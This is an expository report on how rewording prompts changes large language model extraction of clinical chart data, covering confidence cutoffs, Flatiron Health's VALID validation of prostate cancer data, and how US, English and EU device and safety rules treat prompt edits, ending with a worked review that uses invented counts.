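The remedy is to put each report entirely in one set. Yang and Wu applied the same principle to their margins of error by resampling whole patients rather than the separate cases made from each patient. A registry should keep all of a patient's fields in one set when it divides its labeled charts.

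### A new prompt can invalidate the cutoff

Suppose a hospital rewords its prompt and all ten answers in the example stay the same, but the model's confidence scores for the last three rise from 0.75, 0.66 and 0.52 to 0.88, 0.80 and 0.85. With the old cutoff of 0.84, the software now accepts nine answers instead of seven, and three of the nine are wrong. The error rate among accepted answers has risen from 14% to 33%, but a hospital that measured only accuracy and flips would not notice, because overall accuracy is still 70% and the flip rate is zero.

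Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the statistical pattern. A new prompt can break this assumption even if the patients and notes are the same, because the old cases no longer represent the scores the model now produces. Badshah and colleagues list prompt variations among the changes that may weaken their guarantee.

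Shrestha and Kim did not test whether a cutoff chosen with one prompt works with another. They did compare prompts with and without worked examples, and the share of annotated items that GPT-4.1 found was 14.6 percentage points lower without the examples. A change that large probably calls for a new cutoff. The effect of a light rewording is unknown and could well differ between models and fields.

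A hospital that has kept its labeled charts could check with little extra work whether an old cutoff still suits a new prompt. It would run the charts through the new prompt, apply the old cutoff, and compare the error rate and answer rate with the earlier ones. Because the labels describe the charts, they remain valid if the definition of the field hasn't changed. Open-ended extraction is harder to check because the new prompt may produce facts that nobody has graded. A hospital that chooses a new cutoff after every prompt edit also needs to reserve some labeled charts for testing and never use them to choose a cutoff.

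The answer rate gives an early warning without labels. In the example it jumps from 70% to 90%, which should prompt someone to check the accepted answers. But an unchanged answer rate doesn't prove that the cutoff still works, because the software could be accepting a different set of answers. A cutoff also can't replace a flip test, because confidence and flips were only weakly related in Century Health's experiment.

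### Models that don't provide probabilities

The method requires token probabilities, and Shrestha and Kim note that the GPT-5 family and Claude Opus 4.6 don't provide them. A hospital may therefore have to choose between a stronger model and one whose confidence it can measure.

Asking the model how confident it is worked poorly as a substitute in Badshah and colleagues' tests. The AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.45 and 0.50 for all four models on all three benchmarks, so it separated right from wrong judgments no better than chance. It could still look well calibrated. For Llama 3.1 70B on one benchmark, its expected calibration error was 0.059, slightly better than the 0.062 of the researchers' own score, even though its AUROC was 0.49 and their score's was 0.76.

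Agreement between prompts was more useful. Badshah and colleagues asked each model to compare the same two replies in both orders and checked whether it made the same choice. This check needs no token probabilities and had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.77. For chart abstraction, a hospital could run two equivalent prompts and send the case to a person when the answers differ. The hospital would need to test this on its own charts, because the study used judgments of chatbot replies and changed the order of the replies rather than the wording of the prompt.

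### Rare conditions and small patient groups

A valid overall guarantee can still fail patients with rare conditions. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested this on 15 datasets, three of them medical. Their method gives each case a set of plausible answers and sends the case to a person unless the set contains exactly one. They describe how a model can meet an overall target of 90% even if its sets contain the right answer for 96% of common cases but under 1% of rare ones. If 6% of patients have the rare condition, the common cases alone bring the total to 90% (0.96 × 0.94).

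In a registry, a model could confidently answer No for many of the patients with the rare condition, and an abstractor would never review them. Calculating a separate cutoff for each class raised the share of rare cases whose prediction sets contained the right answer by an average of 61.7 percentage points. The data were tables of measurements rather than clinical notes, but the same arithmetic applies to any field where one answer is much more common than the others.

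The same can happen with patient groups. Suppose the software accepts 900 answers about English-speaking patients, 2% of them wrong, and 100 about patients whose notes rely on an interpreter, 30% of them wrong. The overall error rate of 4.8% meets a 5% target, but the second group's data are poor. *Act or Defer*, a paper on models trained on health records, also warns that errors can concentrate among the patients selected for action even when average accuracy is high.

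Separate cutoffs for each group would reveal the problem, but each cutoff needs enough labeled charts from that group. If a small group has too few, or the model's confidence is unreliable for it, the software may have to send all of the group's cases to a person, as it did with the uncertain X-ray findings. This protects accuracy only if someone reviews them. If a research team analyzes only the accepted entries, the study will exclude that group. A hospital should report the answer rate and error rate for each group, and record what happened to the cases the software sent to a person.

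## Flatiron Health's framework for checking extracted cancer data

A confidence cutoff applies to one extracted answer at a time. Researchers who buy extracted data also need to know whether the finished data set gives the right answer to a research question, such as how long patients live on a certain drug. Flatiron Health, a New York company that turns cancer clinics' records into research data for drug makers, has published a framework called VALID (Validation of Accuracy for LLM/ML-Extracted Information and Data) for checking both individual answers and finished data sets. *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the framework as a preprint, and the journal version followed in March 2026. Only the first of VALID's three parts is well suited to finding errors that an edited prompt causes, and only if someone reruns it after the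 edit.

### Three kinds of check

1. For each variable, Flatiron compares the model's answers with those of trained abstractors, overall and within demographic groups.
2. Automated verification checks look for entries that contradict each other or seem implausible. Cohen (2025), in *From entry to insights*, gives the example of a patient who has a specific mutation but no record of the drug that targets it. Aaron Cohen is an oncologist who heads Flatiron's oncology research.
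3. In replication, researchers run the same analysis on model-extracted and human-abstracted data, or compare the result with an outside source such as a national cancer registry.

In a later article, *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, Cohen (2025) explains why the first part isn't enough. A date that is wrong by a few days can put events in the wrong order. Accuracy across all oral drugs can hide poor accuracy on the one drug a researcher wants to study. Small errors also add up across variables. If a study selects patients by four fields, each 95% accurate with independent errors, all four fields are right for only 81% of patients (0.95⁴).

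The framework builds on older work at Flatiron. *Considerations for the Use of Machine Learning Extracted Real-World Data* (Estevez, Benedum and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to evaluate data from earlier machine learning methods. *Replication of Real-World Evidence in Oncology Using Electronic Health Record Data* then tested replication on lung cancer. The researchers selected patients from one database twice, first with abstracted variables and then with machine-extracted ones, and reached similar conclusions. This is a good design because the extraction method is the main difference between the two analyses.

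### Why a second person sets the standard

Flatiron scores the model against one human abstractor's answers, then scores a second abstractor against the same answers. Cohen says in an interview for *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models* (Borfitz, 2025) that Flatiron does this because a test that always counts the human's answers as correct can't identify cases where the model was right and the human was wrong.

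Suppose the model, abstractor A and abstractor B each record a wrong diagnosis date for 8 of 100 patients, and no patient has more than one wrong date. Anyone who treated B's dates as the truth would find that the model matched 84 of them and conclude that it was wrong for 16 patients, twice the real number. But A also matches B on 84 patients, so the difference between the model's and A's agreement with B is zero, which correctly reflects that they are equally accurate.

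The gap can mislead because A and B had the same training and may misread the same charts in the same way. If each gets 8 dates wrong and 4 of those errors are identical, A matches B on 92 patients but the model matches A on only 84, so an equally accurate model looks 8 points worse. Errors that the model shares with both people are a bigger problem, because they don't lower anyone's score. They are also likely, since Flatiron bases its prompts on its abstractors' guidelines, and Cohen told Borfitz that models tend to struggle with the same cases as people.

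Cohen's earlier article describes an extra step in which clinicians settle any disagreement between the two abstractors or between an abstractor and the model, much as the cardiac registry's abstractors settled theirs. The step corrects many errors in the reference standard, but it misses errors that all three share, because nobody rereads the charts on which they agree.

Flatiron used the two-person design to test a model from Anthropic on cancer progression (growth or spread of the disease) in 14 types of cancer. Cohen, Krismer, Magee and colleagues (2025) found in *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* that the model approached the abstractors' performance. Estimates of progression-free survival, the time patients live before the disease worsens or they die, were nearly identical whether the model or the abstractors extracted the data. Flatiron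 Health (2025) announced that the F1 scores were similar too, but gave no figures.

The model did less well on endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer. Flatiron analyzed the errors and found that the model confused the tests that first establish advanced disease with early signs of progression. An average over 14 cancers could easily have hidden these weaknesses, and Cohen deserves credit for presenting them.

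### Two prostate cancer data sets

Flatiron has published more numbers for prostate cancer. *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer* (Ward, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied all three parts of the framework to US records. *A framework for evaluating performance of LLM-based extraction from the electronic health record* (Seidl-Rathkopf, Schwarz, Viani and colleagues, 2025) began with double abstraction in the UK and Germany and left the other two parts for later. *Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, 2026) completed all three for the UK in November 2026.

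| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the extracted data | 373,524 | 13,901 |
| Patients read by two abstractors | 349–500 per test set | 587 |
| F1 gap to abstractors, first diagnosis date | 2.1 points | within 2.6 points |
| F1 gap to abstractors, date of metastatic disease | 2.1 points | within 2.3 points |
| Median survival with hormone-blocking drugs, model against abstractors | 25.3 and 24.4 months | 44.8 and 42.3 months |
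| Median survival with a second drug type, model against abstractors | 15.8 and 15.9 months (PARP inhibitors) | 37.1 and 37.0 months (taxanes) |

The UK survival times start when the cancer spreads, and the two studies selected patients differently, so the survival figures are not comparable between countries.

The accuracy gaps are small, and the test sets are too small to measure them precisely. If only one of the model and the abstractor was right for 10% of 500 patients, the margin of error on the gap would be nearly 3 points either way, so the true gap could plausibly be zero or almost 5 points. Neither abstract gives the F1 scores, so a reader can't tell whether the abstractors scored 95% or 80%.

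One UK verification check found that 0.3% of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis had had their prostate removed, compared with 15.2% of those whose cancer came back later, as a doctor would expect. The US check is harder to interpret. It counted patients who had more than one line (course) of treatment while their metastatic cancer still responded to hormone therapy. This should be fairly uncommon, since a new line often starts when the cancer stops responding. The share was 3.3 percentage points higher in the model's data than in the abstractors'. Hankinson (2026), in *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research*, calls this reassuring but does not report the underlying percentages. A rise from 30% to 33.3% would be minor, while a rise from 3% to 6.3% would more than double the number of suspicious cases.

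Hankinson, a clinical director at Flatiron, also describes the US survival results as clinically interchangeable. That is fair for a difference of 0.9 months in two years, though the published margins of error suggest it is at the edge of what chance would produce. The UK margins are much wider, so a true difference of five months between the two kinds of data could have gone unnoticed for the hormone-blocking drugs.

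Lhoste and colleagues also compared the data the model extracted with the national cancer registry. One-year survival for stage IV disease was 85.4% in the extracted data and 84.3% in the registry. The share of patients with metastatic disease at diagnosis was 18.6% in the extracted data and 16.4% in the registry. These gaps could reflect differences between the patient groups as well as extraction errors. Still, this comparison is the most independent evidence in either study, because Flatiron's abstractors did not produce the registry.

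That independence matters because Flatiron sells the data it is validating. Everyone named on the two prostate studies works for the company, an affiliate of the drug maker Roche. Hankinson's article recommends the data to drug companies for regulatory submissions. Flatiron also chose which checks and survival analyses to publish. None of this makes the results wrong, but the evidence would be stronger if an outside group abstracted a few hundred of the same charts.

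### Errors that cancel in the total

Replication results can be good even when many entries about individual patients are wrong. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 186 have metastatic disease at diagnosis, the same share as in the UK data. With the original prompt, the model classifies all 1,000 correctly. After an edit to the prompt, it records 20 of the 186 as non-metastatic and 20 other patients as metastatic, leaving the total at 186.

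The data set still shows 18.6% with metastatic disease, so the change doesn't affect a researcher who only needs that percentage. But it could matter a great deal to the 40 patients. Cohen hopes extracted data will help match patients to clinical trials, and software searching for metastatic disease would now miss 20 people who might qualify.

Even in population estimates, errors that cancel in a count can still distort a comparison between groups. Suppose one-year survival is 85% for metastatic patients and 98% for the rest, and the 40 misclassified patients have the same survival rates as their true groups. Survival in the group labeled metastatic would then be 86.4%, because the group includes 20 patients without metastatic disease. That 1.4-point increase would be easy to dismiss, since the UK data differed from the national registry by 1.1 points on a similar measure.

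The reverse can happen too. If a new prompt dates every progression two weeks earlier, perhaps by using the date of the scan instead of the clinic visit, few patients would be worse off. But if a drug company compared its trial patients with patients in Flatiron's records, progression-free survival would look two weeks shorter among the Flatiron patients, making the company's drug look better than it is.

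### What each part would detect

Cohen gives an example from Flatiron's prompts, an instruction to classify tumor flare (a temporary apparent worsening) as pseudoprogression rather than true progression. If someone deleted that instruction while shortening the prompt, the model might start recording flares as progression. The table compares this with three other possible effects of an edit, assuming Flatiron reruns every check with the new prompt.

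| Effect of the edit | Accuracy against abstractors | Verification checks | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 patients lose metastatic status and 20 gain it, as above | F1 falls from 1 to 0.89 | Find only patients whose other entries conflict | Same percentage; survival moves by about a point |
| Every diagnosis date moves two weeks later | Little change if dates within 30 days count as right | Some treatments now start before diagnosis | Survival from diagnosis shortens by two weeks, probably too little to notice |
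| Tumor flare counts as progression | Falls if the test set has enough flares | May find many progressions soon after treatment starts | Progression-free survival shortens if flares are common |
| 10 old errors disappear and 10 new ones of the same kind appear | No change | Find only patients whose other entries conflict | Little or no change |

Lhoste and colleagues used the 30-day tolerance for diagnosis dates. It is reasonable for a survival study, but it means the verification checks may find a shift in dates that the accuracy score misses. The checks can also detect results that are possible but unexpected. Cohen describes reviewing a data set because it has more stage IV disease than expected, which might well reveal a prompt edit that shifts many patients' stages in the same direction. The checks would not detect a plausible but wrong stage in a single chart.

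Replication tests the whole chain of variables in the group a researcher wants to study. It is also the slowest way to check a prompt edit, because the model has to extract all of that group's data again. If the result changes, replication doesn't show which variable caused the change, and a new research question may have no earlier result to replicate.

Rerunning the accuracy test takes much less work, because Flatiron would only need to run the new prompt on charts that its abstractors have already read, such as those of the 587 UK patients. Without that rerun, the published F1 gap reflects a prompt that is no longer in use.

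A flip count would reveal all four effects, including the last, where the accuracy score stays the same. The flip count isn't one of VALID's three parts, but it can cover far more charts than the accuracy test. An edit that changed 1% of entries for one variable would affect about 3,700 patients in the US data but only about 5 in a test set of 500. If Flatiron ran both prompts on 5,000 unlabeled charts, it would find about 50 changed entries.

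### When Flatiron repeats the checks

Cohen writes that Flatiron no longer releases a new machine-extracted data set without applying VALID, and Flatiron Health (2026) announced that VALID applies to every data set made with a language model. Hankinson describes a repeatable process for continuous evaluation. But neither these articles nor the framework's abstract mentions prompt versions or specifies whether a prompt edit or a model update requires a new validation.

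Validation at release is enough if one fixed configuration produces the whole data set and Flatiron tests that same configuration. It is less adequate if the company later adds patients or visits, because the older rows could come from one prompt and the newer rows from another. A change in prompt could then cause an apparent change in treatment over time.

Flatiron's engineers and clinicians revise the prompts after error analysis, as they did for the 14 cancers. In a separate study of breast cancer, the model found a smaller share of metastatic cases in patients aged 75 and over, and Cohen suggested to Borfitz that different prompts might help with gaps like this. A revised prompt could improve results for older patients but worsen them for another group, so Flatiron would need to rerun the comparison for every group, on charts left out of the error analysis.

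Stanford reruns its test sets whenever a supplier changes the model. Flatiron could do the same whenever it edits a prompt, and buyers could ask for evidence that it does. Cohen's article ends with a checklist for buyers that covers accuracy measures, reference data, patient subgroups and replication. It does not cover which prompt and model version produced the data, or whether the supplier has changed either since the test.

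## Medical device and clinical safety rules applied to a prompt change

As of December 2026, the main device rules, clinical safety standards and voluntary guidelines in the United States, England and the European Union do not specifically require anyone to test whether a chart abstraction tool gives the same answers when its prompt is reworded. Several imply that someone should check a tool after it changes. England's standards come closest to a requirement, while in the United States much depends on what the hospital does with the extracted data.

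Suppose a hospital buys a tool that identifies multiple sclerosis (MS) subtype from clinical notes, and hospital staff change the prompt from "Which MS subtype does this note document?" to "State the MS subtype recorded in this note". The meaning is the same, but in Century Health's test even the most consistent model changed 7% to 8% of its subtype answers after edits of this kind.

### When the tool is a medical device in the United States

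The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A 2016 law excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including software for running a health care facility and some decision support for clinicians. The current guidance on decision support, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists as final, dates from January 6, 2026. It replaced a 2022 version that critics considered stricter than the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

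Two FDA officials set out the legal test in a March presentation, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. Decision support software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, which can include discharge summaries.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgment.
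- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A tool that only fills a research registry is probably not a device, because nobody uses its output to treat the patient whose chart it read. If a clinic used the subtype field to list patients whose treatment is due for review, the tool would be closer to decision support. It could still meet all four conditions, provided the neurologist can see the passage behind each entry. Similarly, one of the FDA's examples of a non-device is software that uses a patient's diagnosis and biopsy results to identify whether they are in the approved population for a chemotherapy drug.

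Whether software counts as a medical device depends heavily on how it is used. In the cardiac registry, the model nearly always got the reason for a catheter laboratory visit wrong. That reason depends on symptoms, ECGs and blood tests. The FDA's examples of devices include software that uses ECG reports and blood tests from the record to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The facts are much the same, but a registry records them after the visit, whereas the FDA's example gives a specific diagnosis to a clinician who must act quickly. Device law can therefore cover an accurate alert while excluding a very inaccurate abstraction tool.

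Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning doesn't change what the tool is for, so it wouldn't turn a non-device into a device. Adding "and recommend the best treatment" to the prompt might, because recommending a single treatment fails the third condition. Even then, the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

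For the fourth condition, Faruq and Deoras recommend that the software or its labeling describe the data behind it and the results of clinical validation studies. A vendor's accuracy figure doesn't cover a prompt that the hospital has since edited, so the recommendation implies some new validation. The recommended contents don't include a flip rate.

### Planned changes to a device

If the tool is a device, its manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan. Congress created these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. A plan describes the intended changes, the method for testing each one, and the risks and benefits. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

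A plan for the subtype tool could allow new wording as long as the definitions and permitted answers stay the same. It might require at least 95% accuracy on 400 reserved charts and allow no more than 2% of answers to change. In its guidance, the FDA asks for test methods and acceptance criteria but lets the manufacturer propose them, so the manufacturer would choose whether to limit changed answers and at what level. Plans can also cover changes that differ from site to site, which would be useful where hospitals use different templates.

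The manufacturer must decide whether a change outside the plan could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the device normally needs a new FDA review. The size of a prompt edit is a poor guide to its effect. In Morgado and colleagues' test, a new template layout alone made one model's output almost useless.

### The end of federal AI disclosures

Most chart abstraction tools probably fall outside FDA device review. But the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has required some disclosure about AI through its certification program for electronic record software. Hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), makers of certified software have had to give users a list of 31 facts, often called a model card, about each predictive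 tool. The list includes the tool's intended use, training data, known risks, validation results and monitoring plan.

ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) counts language models as predictive tools and includes administrative uses, so a chart abstraction tool that supports decisions could qualify. The duty to provide a model card covers only tools that the software vendor supplies, which ONC's *DSI Explainer* (2024) defines as those the vendor wrote, developed or explicitly offered to customers. A vendor's default prompt could therefore need a model card. A prompt template written by the hospital would not need one, and neither would a tool that the hospital bought separately from another company, as many hospitals do.

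The requirement is about to end. ONC published the HTI-5 rule on October 28, 2026, and GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* gives its effective date as December 28, with a few parts taking effect on January 1. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes the model cards and the duty to manage the tools' risks, including monitoring for declining performance. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) puts the final number removed at 14, so ONC dropped more than half of the proposed removals but still ended the model cards.

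According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons for the removal were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who buy and oversee the tools. For chart abstraction, these commenters have the better argument, because someone choosing between two vendors has more reason to open a model card than an abstractor reading a chart, who has little.

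The nondiscrimination rule remains and requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from tools that support patient care. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that gaps in accuracy between patient groups can change with the prompt, so a careful hospital would compare accuracy across groups after editing a prompt. The rule doesn't require this comparison, and it may not apply to a tool used only for a registry.

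Nonalgorithmic sensibly advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update. The list was not designed around prompts, however, so a hospital could add a clause requiring the vendor to report every change to its default prompt, with the old and new text and the results of any comparison.

### Extracted data as evidence about drugs

The FDA's July 2024 guidance on health-record data asks drug makers that submit abstracted data to specify, in the study protocol, the assumptions and parameters of any algorithm used for extraction and how they validated the method. A prompt would reasonably count as one of those parameters. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug submissions goes further by calling for more evidence when the model has more influence on a decision or when a wrong decision would have worse consequences.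 Neither document calls for testing with reworded prompts.

The FDA's own research gives some idea of current practice. In *LLM and CQL computable phenotypes for myocarditis* (Gaspar, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the FDA, the nonprofit MITRE and two health systems used Llama 3.3 70B to look for inflammation of the heart muscle after COVID-19 vaccination. They adjusted the prompts on ten patients and tested them on 25 others, with 24 yes/no questions for each patient. The model's answers led to the correct outcome for 23 of the 25, which is compatible with a true accuracy from 74% to 99%.

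The team followed good practice by publishing the prompts, keeping the test patients separate, and calculating margins of error by resampling whole patients. It also reran the analysis twice, once with 23 uncorrected reference answers and once without the heart-tracing questions, on which the clinicians had agreed no better than chance. It did not reword the prompts in either rerun.

The study's pipeline could be quite sensitive to prompt wording because it split long records into pieces and counted a finding as present if the model answered yes for any piece. Suppose a record has ten pieces, none of which contains the finding, and a new prompt raises the chance of a false yes from 1% to 2% per piece. If errors in different pieces are independent, the chance of a false finding for that patient rises from about 10% to 18%. This was a small feasibility study and doesn't set a standard for drug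 submissions, but a company that copied its method would have good reason to test other wordings.

### England's clinical safety standards

England's standards cover health software that can influence direct patient care, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organization that deploys the software, such as a hospital. Both would probably apply to the clinic's list of patients due for treatment review, but they might not apply to a tool that only fills a research registry.

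In the 2018 editions, each organization must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk. The officer oversees a hazard log, which records what could go wrong, how likely and serious it is, and what would reduce the risk. For the subtype tool, an entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The list omits a patient with secondary progressive disease |
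| Possible cause | A reworded prompt returns Not Documented although a letter names the subtype |
| Possible harm | The patient's treatment review is late |
| Existing control | The neurologist sees the patient once a year |
| Further control | An abstractor reads every chart whose answer changed after the edit |

The organization then writes a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risks are acceptable. The manufacturer's safety case covers the product as supplied, while the hospital's covers the product as its staff set it up and use it.

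Both standards require the organization to apply its risk process to later modifications. A hospital that rewords the prompt has changed the deployed system, so it has to assess the edit and update the hazard log and safety case where necessary. The standards don't specify how many charts to test the new prompt on, and a safety officer could approve the change after reading the two prompts and judging that they mean the same thing. That would be a weak assessment, given how often equivalent prompts have produced different answers. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a hospital should check which edition applies before it relies on the 2018 wording.

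### Substantial changes in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software must serve a medical purpose to be a device. Official guidance adds that it must act for the benefit of individual patients, and excludes software intended only for registers or epidemiological studies. This boundary is close to the American one, so the registry tool probably would not count as a device, while the treatment list could.

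Many devices need approval from an independent certifier called a notified body. The manufacturer needs further approval for a change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. Anyone else who modifies a device on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. That could include a hospital, although a separate provision relaxes some duties for devices that hospitals make and use in-house.

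The EU's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A medical device counts as high-risk if it contains or consists of AI and needs assessment by a notified body. Its provider must keep it appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life. A hospital that substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider and takes on those obligations.

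Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning doesn't change the tool's intended purpose, but it could still affect compliance. The hospital can't tell whether it does by comparing the two wordings. If the new prompt makes the tool miss many more patients with secondary progressive disease, the edit could be a substantial modification. A provider could avoid some of this uncertainty by including prompt edits, with limits and tests, in the original assessment.

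The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2, 2028. Hospitals therefore do not yet have these duties in December 2026, but the device regulation already applies.

### Voluntary guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. The guidance recommends that hospitals establish governance for AI, validate tools locally, monitor them in proportion to risk and report safety events confidentially. A hospital that follows this advice could review prompt edits through the same processes. The guidance does not specify a prompt-stability test or a maximum flip rate.

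TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for medical studies of language models, covers prompts more directly. Researchers who follow it describe how they designed and selected their prompts and which data they used to develop them. This would help readers spot a result like Century Health's, where the researchers optimized and scored prompts on the same 50 cases. But TRIPOD-LLM sets standards for reporting rather than testing, so a study that tested only one wording could still follow it fully.

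### Responsibility after a local edit

The table covers cases where the hospital itself edited the prompt. "Implied" means that a general duty or recommendation gives a reason to test reworded prompts but does not mention such testing.

| Rule or guideline | Prompt-stability testing | Who is responsible after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| FDA decision support criteria | Implied by the recommended validation summary | The vendor for the product it markets; the criteria do not assign the hospital's edit |
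| FDA change control plan | Implied if the plan covers prompts | The manufacturer for changes within its plan |
| US certification, until December 28 | Omitted | The software maker for what it supplies; its duty does not cover the hospital's own template |
| FDA guidance on health-record data | Implied by validation of the extraction method | The company submitting the data |
| DCB0129 | Implied by review after a change | The manufacturer for its own product and changes |
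| DCB0160 | Implied by review after a change | The hospital |
| EU device regulation | Implied if the edit could affect safety or performance | The hospital, if its edit may affect compliance |
| EU AI Act, not yet applicable to devices | Implied for high-risk systems | The hospital, if the edit is a substantial modification |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Implied by local validation and monitoring | The hospital, voluntarily |
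| TRIPOD-LLM | Omitted, but prompt development must be reported | The researchers who publish the study |

The largest gap is in the United States, for tools that are not medical devices. No federal rule in the table clearly makes the vendor or the hospital responsible for checking the edited prompt, so their contract has to assign that responsibility. It could reasonably require the vendor to test changes to the model and its default prompt, and the hospital to test changes to its own template. Each would have to tell the other before making a change.

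Even then, the vendor and the hospital may disagree about what caused an error. Suppose the vendor updates its default prompt on Monday, the hospital edits its template on Tuesday, and an abstractor notices strange answers on Wednesday. If both have kept the old versions, the hospital can run all four combinations of old and new text on the same 500 charts. These 2,000 queries would cost $320 at ChatEHR's average price of $0.16 each. The results would show whether the answers changed because of the vendor's update, the hospital's edit, or only the two together.

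Records of human corrections are useful too. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, which raised the total to 84%. These figures became public only because the government had kept the records. They don't measure prompt sensitivity, but a hospital that logs the prompt version beside each correction could see whether corrections become more common after a prompt edit.

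### The cost of a new requirement

Cost and lack of expertise are serious arguments against making prompt testing compulsory. A hospital that abstracts 300 fields with a separate query for each, edits every prompt monthly, and tests each new version on 500 charts would run 1.8 million queries a year. At ChatEHR's price, that would cost $288,000, not including staff time to review changed answers. A small hospital may also have no one who can design the test or interpret the results.

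Compulsory testing could also do harm. A team that knows its prompt has a mistake might leave it in place to avoid the paperwork. A small hospital might drop the tool and return to manual abstraction, which Neuse and colleagues found slower and less accurate than correcting a model's output. Even a fairly high flip rate may not justify much effort for an internal count that affects neither care nor payment. Kolbeinsson and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit to patients is unproven.

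These are good reasons to reject one heavy test for every edit. They are less convincing against a test scaled to risk, which the FDA's draft on drug submissions and the Joint Commission's guidance already favor in general terms. If the hospital with 300 fields ran the full comparison only on the ten that matter most and need the most judgment, its yearly bill for queries would fall to $9,600. One workable scale would be:

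| Use of the field | Check after a rewording |
|---|---|
| Internal count with no effect on care or payment | Save both prompts and compare answers on 100 recent charts |
| Registry, research or payment | Compare answers on 500 charts and have an abstractor read the changed ones |
| Choosing patients for treatment review | Do the same, rerun labeled charts for each permitted answer, and have a clinician approve the edit |

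The smallest check compares 100 answers from the new prompt with the old prompt's answers, and it costs $16 in queries when the old answers are already on file. If none of the 100 answers changes, the true rate of change is probably below 3%. That is enough assurance for an internal count, but not for identifying a rare subtype that determines who gets a treatment review.

An administrative field is not always low risk. Medicare's sepsis measure is a reporting task, but a hospital loses money if it fails to meet the program's requirements. A field's use can also change, as when a clinic starts choosing patients from a subtype column that researchers created. The hospital should base the level of testing on the field's current use and raise it before putting the field to a riskier use.

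Small hospitals don't have to do all of this themselves. A vendor with many customers can test its default prompt once on charts from several of them and share the results. A hospital that never edits the prompt would then only need to be told of the vendor's changes and run a small check on its own charts. A hospital that edits the prompt would have to test its own wording, since the vendor's results don't cover it.

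## A worked safety review of one chart variable

In this example, an invented hospital wants to fill one yes-or-no field, "prior heart attack documented," from its clinic notes. It has the vendor's default prompt, its own prompt template, and 400 notes that two abstractors have each read. All the counts are also invented.

| Result | Notes |
|---|---|
| Both prompts right | 344 |
| Only the vendor default right | 24 |
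| Only the hospital template right | 24 |
| Neither right | 8 |

The two prompts give different answers on 48 of the 400 notes (12%), and the template misses far more of the real heart attacks. The hospital might still conclude that it can use either prompt, because each gives the right answer on 368 notes (92%). An eight-step review would reveal the disagreement and the missed heart attacks before anyone relied on the field.

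| Step | What the hospital decides or measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use and harm | The purpose of the field and the cost of each kind of error | Judgment |
| 2. Prompt set | The wordings to compare, and whether they mean the same | Judgment for the choice, some evidence for the checks |
| 3. Accuracy | Right answers for each field, permitted answer and patient group | Strong evidence that averages hide weak spots |
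| 4. Flips | The number and direction of changed answers | Strong evidence that flips occur, judgment on how many to accept |
| 5. Calibration | The match between confidence and accuracy under each prompt | Mostly arithmetic, with few direct tests on charts |
| 6. Abstention and workload | The answers that go to a person | Some evidence, mostly from comparing models rather than prompts |
| 7. Release rule | The results that allow the field into use | Judgment |
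| 8. Retesting | The changes that require a new test | Evidence that changes matter, judgment on the thresholds |

The hospital applies the release rule in step 7 but should write it during step 1, because a team that has seen the results can easily choose limits that its favorite prompt meets.

### The cost of each error

The invented hospital wants a list of patients who have had a heart attack, so that a pharmacist can check whether they take the usual preventive drugs. If the model misses a heart attack, the patient stays off the list and probably nobody notices. After a false Yes, the pharmacist loses a few minutes checking the chart. If a research team used the same field to select patients for a study, a false Yes could be the worse error, because it would put people who never had a heart attack into the study group.

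The clinicians who will use the list have to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more patient, because no experiment can determine that.

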